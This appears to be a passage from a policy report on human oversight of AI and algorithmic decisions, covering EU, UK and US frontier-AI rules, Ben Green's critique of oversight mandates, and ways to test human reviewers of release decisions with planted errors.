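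The ICO spoke to more than 30 employers about automated recruitment and found that they often relied on the tools alone, without effective human oversight, according to A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations on the use of automated decision-making* (2026).

### Rules that reach a release decision

American state laws on *frontier AI*, meaning the most capable models, come closest to regulating release decisions. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe how the developer reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to deploy a model or use it extensively in-house. But the Act lets the developer choose who does the reviewing, what they read and how much an AI may do for them.

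New York's law also relies on documents such as safety protocols, and it does not appear to set a standard for individual reviewers either. Pistillo and colleagues conclude that existing and proposed frameworks largely do not require companies to disclose how much of this work they have handed to AI. They want the reports these laws require to include that information.

| Rule | Whom or what it covers | Does it reach an internal release decision? |
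|---|---|---|
| Article 14 of the EU AI Act | People who oversee a high-risk AI system in use | Not normally |
| Article 22 of the GDPR, including SCHUFA | Significant automated decisions about an individual | No |
| UK test of meaningful human involvement | Significant automated decisions about an individual | No |
| California's and New York's frontier AI laws | Developers of the most capable models | Yes, but apparently without a standard for the reviewers |

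The FTC's order on Meta also covers release decisions, but only on privacy, and its provisions on privacy reviews do not explicitly require a person to carry them out. A company that releases an ordinary chatbot for teenagers based on an AI-written summary may therefore break none of these oversight rules, even if nobody on its panel opens the logs.

### Green's objection to oversight duties

Ben Green, who ran the experiment on risk scores with Chen, thinks that laws requiring meaningful human review can do harm. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 policy documents that call for human oversight. He argues that most evidence suggests people cannot reliably do what these policies expect of them. In his view, the policies therefore make flawed systems seem safe enough to use, when governments should be asking whether to use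 them at all.

Green finds the same problem in demands for frequent overrides. Some official guidance says regulators should treat an algorithm's decisions as solely automated if people agree with it too often. But Green cites substantial evidence that people's overrides tend to make decisions worse, as they did at Company C. He argues that if an algorithm is so unreliable that people regularly have to overrule it, its owner should improve it or stop using it.

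One of Green's examples is *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, as long as they used their own discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this is contradictory, because the score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, and there is no reason to use it if it may not change any.

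Oversight duties can also shift blame onto the people who use a system. After a facial recognition system in Detroit led to the wrongful arrest of a Black man, the three companies behind the system blamed its users, and the police chief later blamed "sloppy" investigative work. The chief himself said the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the chief and the companies more responsible than the officers because they chose to put such a system into use.

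Green's claim about what people can do is too pessimistic as a general rule. The child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County were less likely to follow wrong scores, and Google DeepMind's raters beat its AI on the sentences where the AI's confidence was lowest. Green accepts that better design could improve oversight, for example by asking people for a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's advice. But his point about blame holds even when reviewers are fairly good. The child-safety specialist is easy to blame for the nine Spanish conversations because she signed, although someone else decided to show her two pages instead of 4,000.

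Green adds that even perfect oversight would not fix a system whose purpose is wrong. A panel could catch every error in the summary and never ask whether a company should offer 14-year-olds a companion that remembers everything they tell it.

### Evidence before use

Green would keep human oversight but reverse the burden of proof, so that oversight is presumed ineffective until an agency shows otherwise. Before adopting an algorithm, the agency would have to justify in writing why it is suitable and provide evidence that people can oversee it. Developers would test the combination of people and algorithm first on lay people, because such tests are quick and cheap, and then on the professionals who would use it. The agency would keep monitoring how those professionals use the algorithm after adopting it. The public or an elected body would also have to approve the plan, much as the city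 council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, must approve surveillance technology before city departments may use it.

A private company can adopt the first part of this proposal more easily than the second. It can test its reviewers with planted errors before it relies on a reviewing model, but a public vote on every new feature would be impractical. Publishing the share of planted errors that reviewers catch would at least let outsiders judge whether the human review deserves any trust.

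The company also has to decide what the test should prove. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three increasingly demanding standards. The first requires reviewers only to take over when the AI fails or reaches its limits. The second also requires them to detect its errors. The third, complementarity, also requires them to leave correct recommendations alone. The second standard may be enough for release decisions, because a company could reasonably accept some needless delays if its reviewers reliably stop harmful launches.

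Laux proposes building distrust of human overseers into the institutions they work for. Overseers may lack competence or have the wrong incentives, so his principles include written justifications, limited terms of office, collective decisions, limited powers for each institution, accountability and transparency. He designed them mainly for public bodies, but most would suit a release panel. Limited terms, for instance, would make it harder for a product team to cultivate a lenient reviewer. Collective decisions would help less, because reviewers who read the same summary tend to miss the same things.

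Neither approach is enough on its own. A company under pressure to launch could plant only obvious errors and then report that its reviewers caught 95% of them. An evaluator who does not report to the product team should therefore choose the errors, include missing flags as well as false statements, and be free to publish a bad result.
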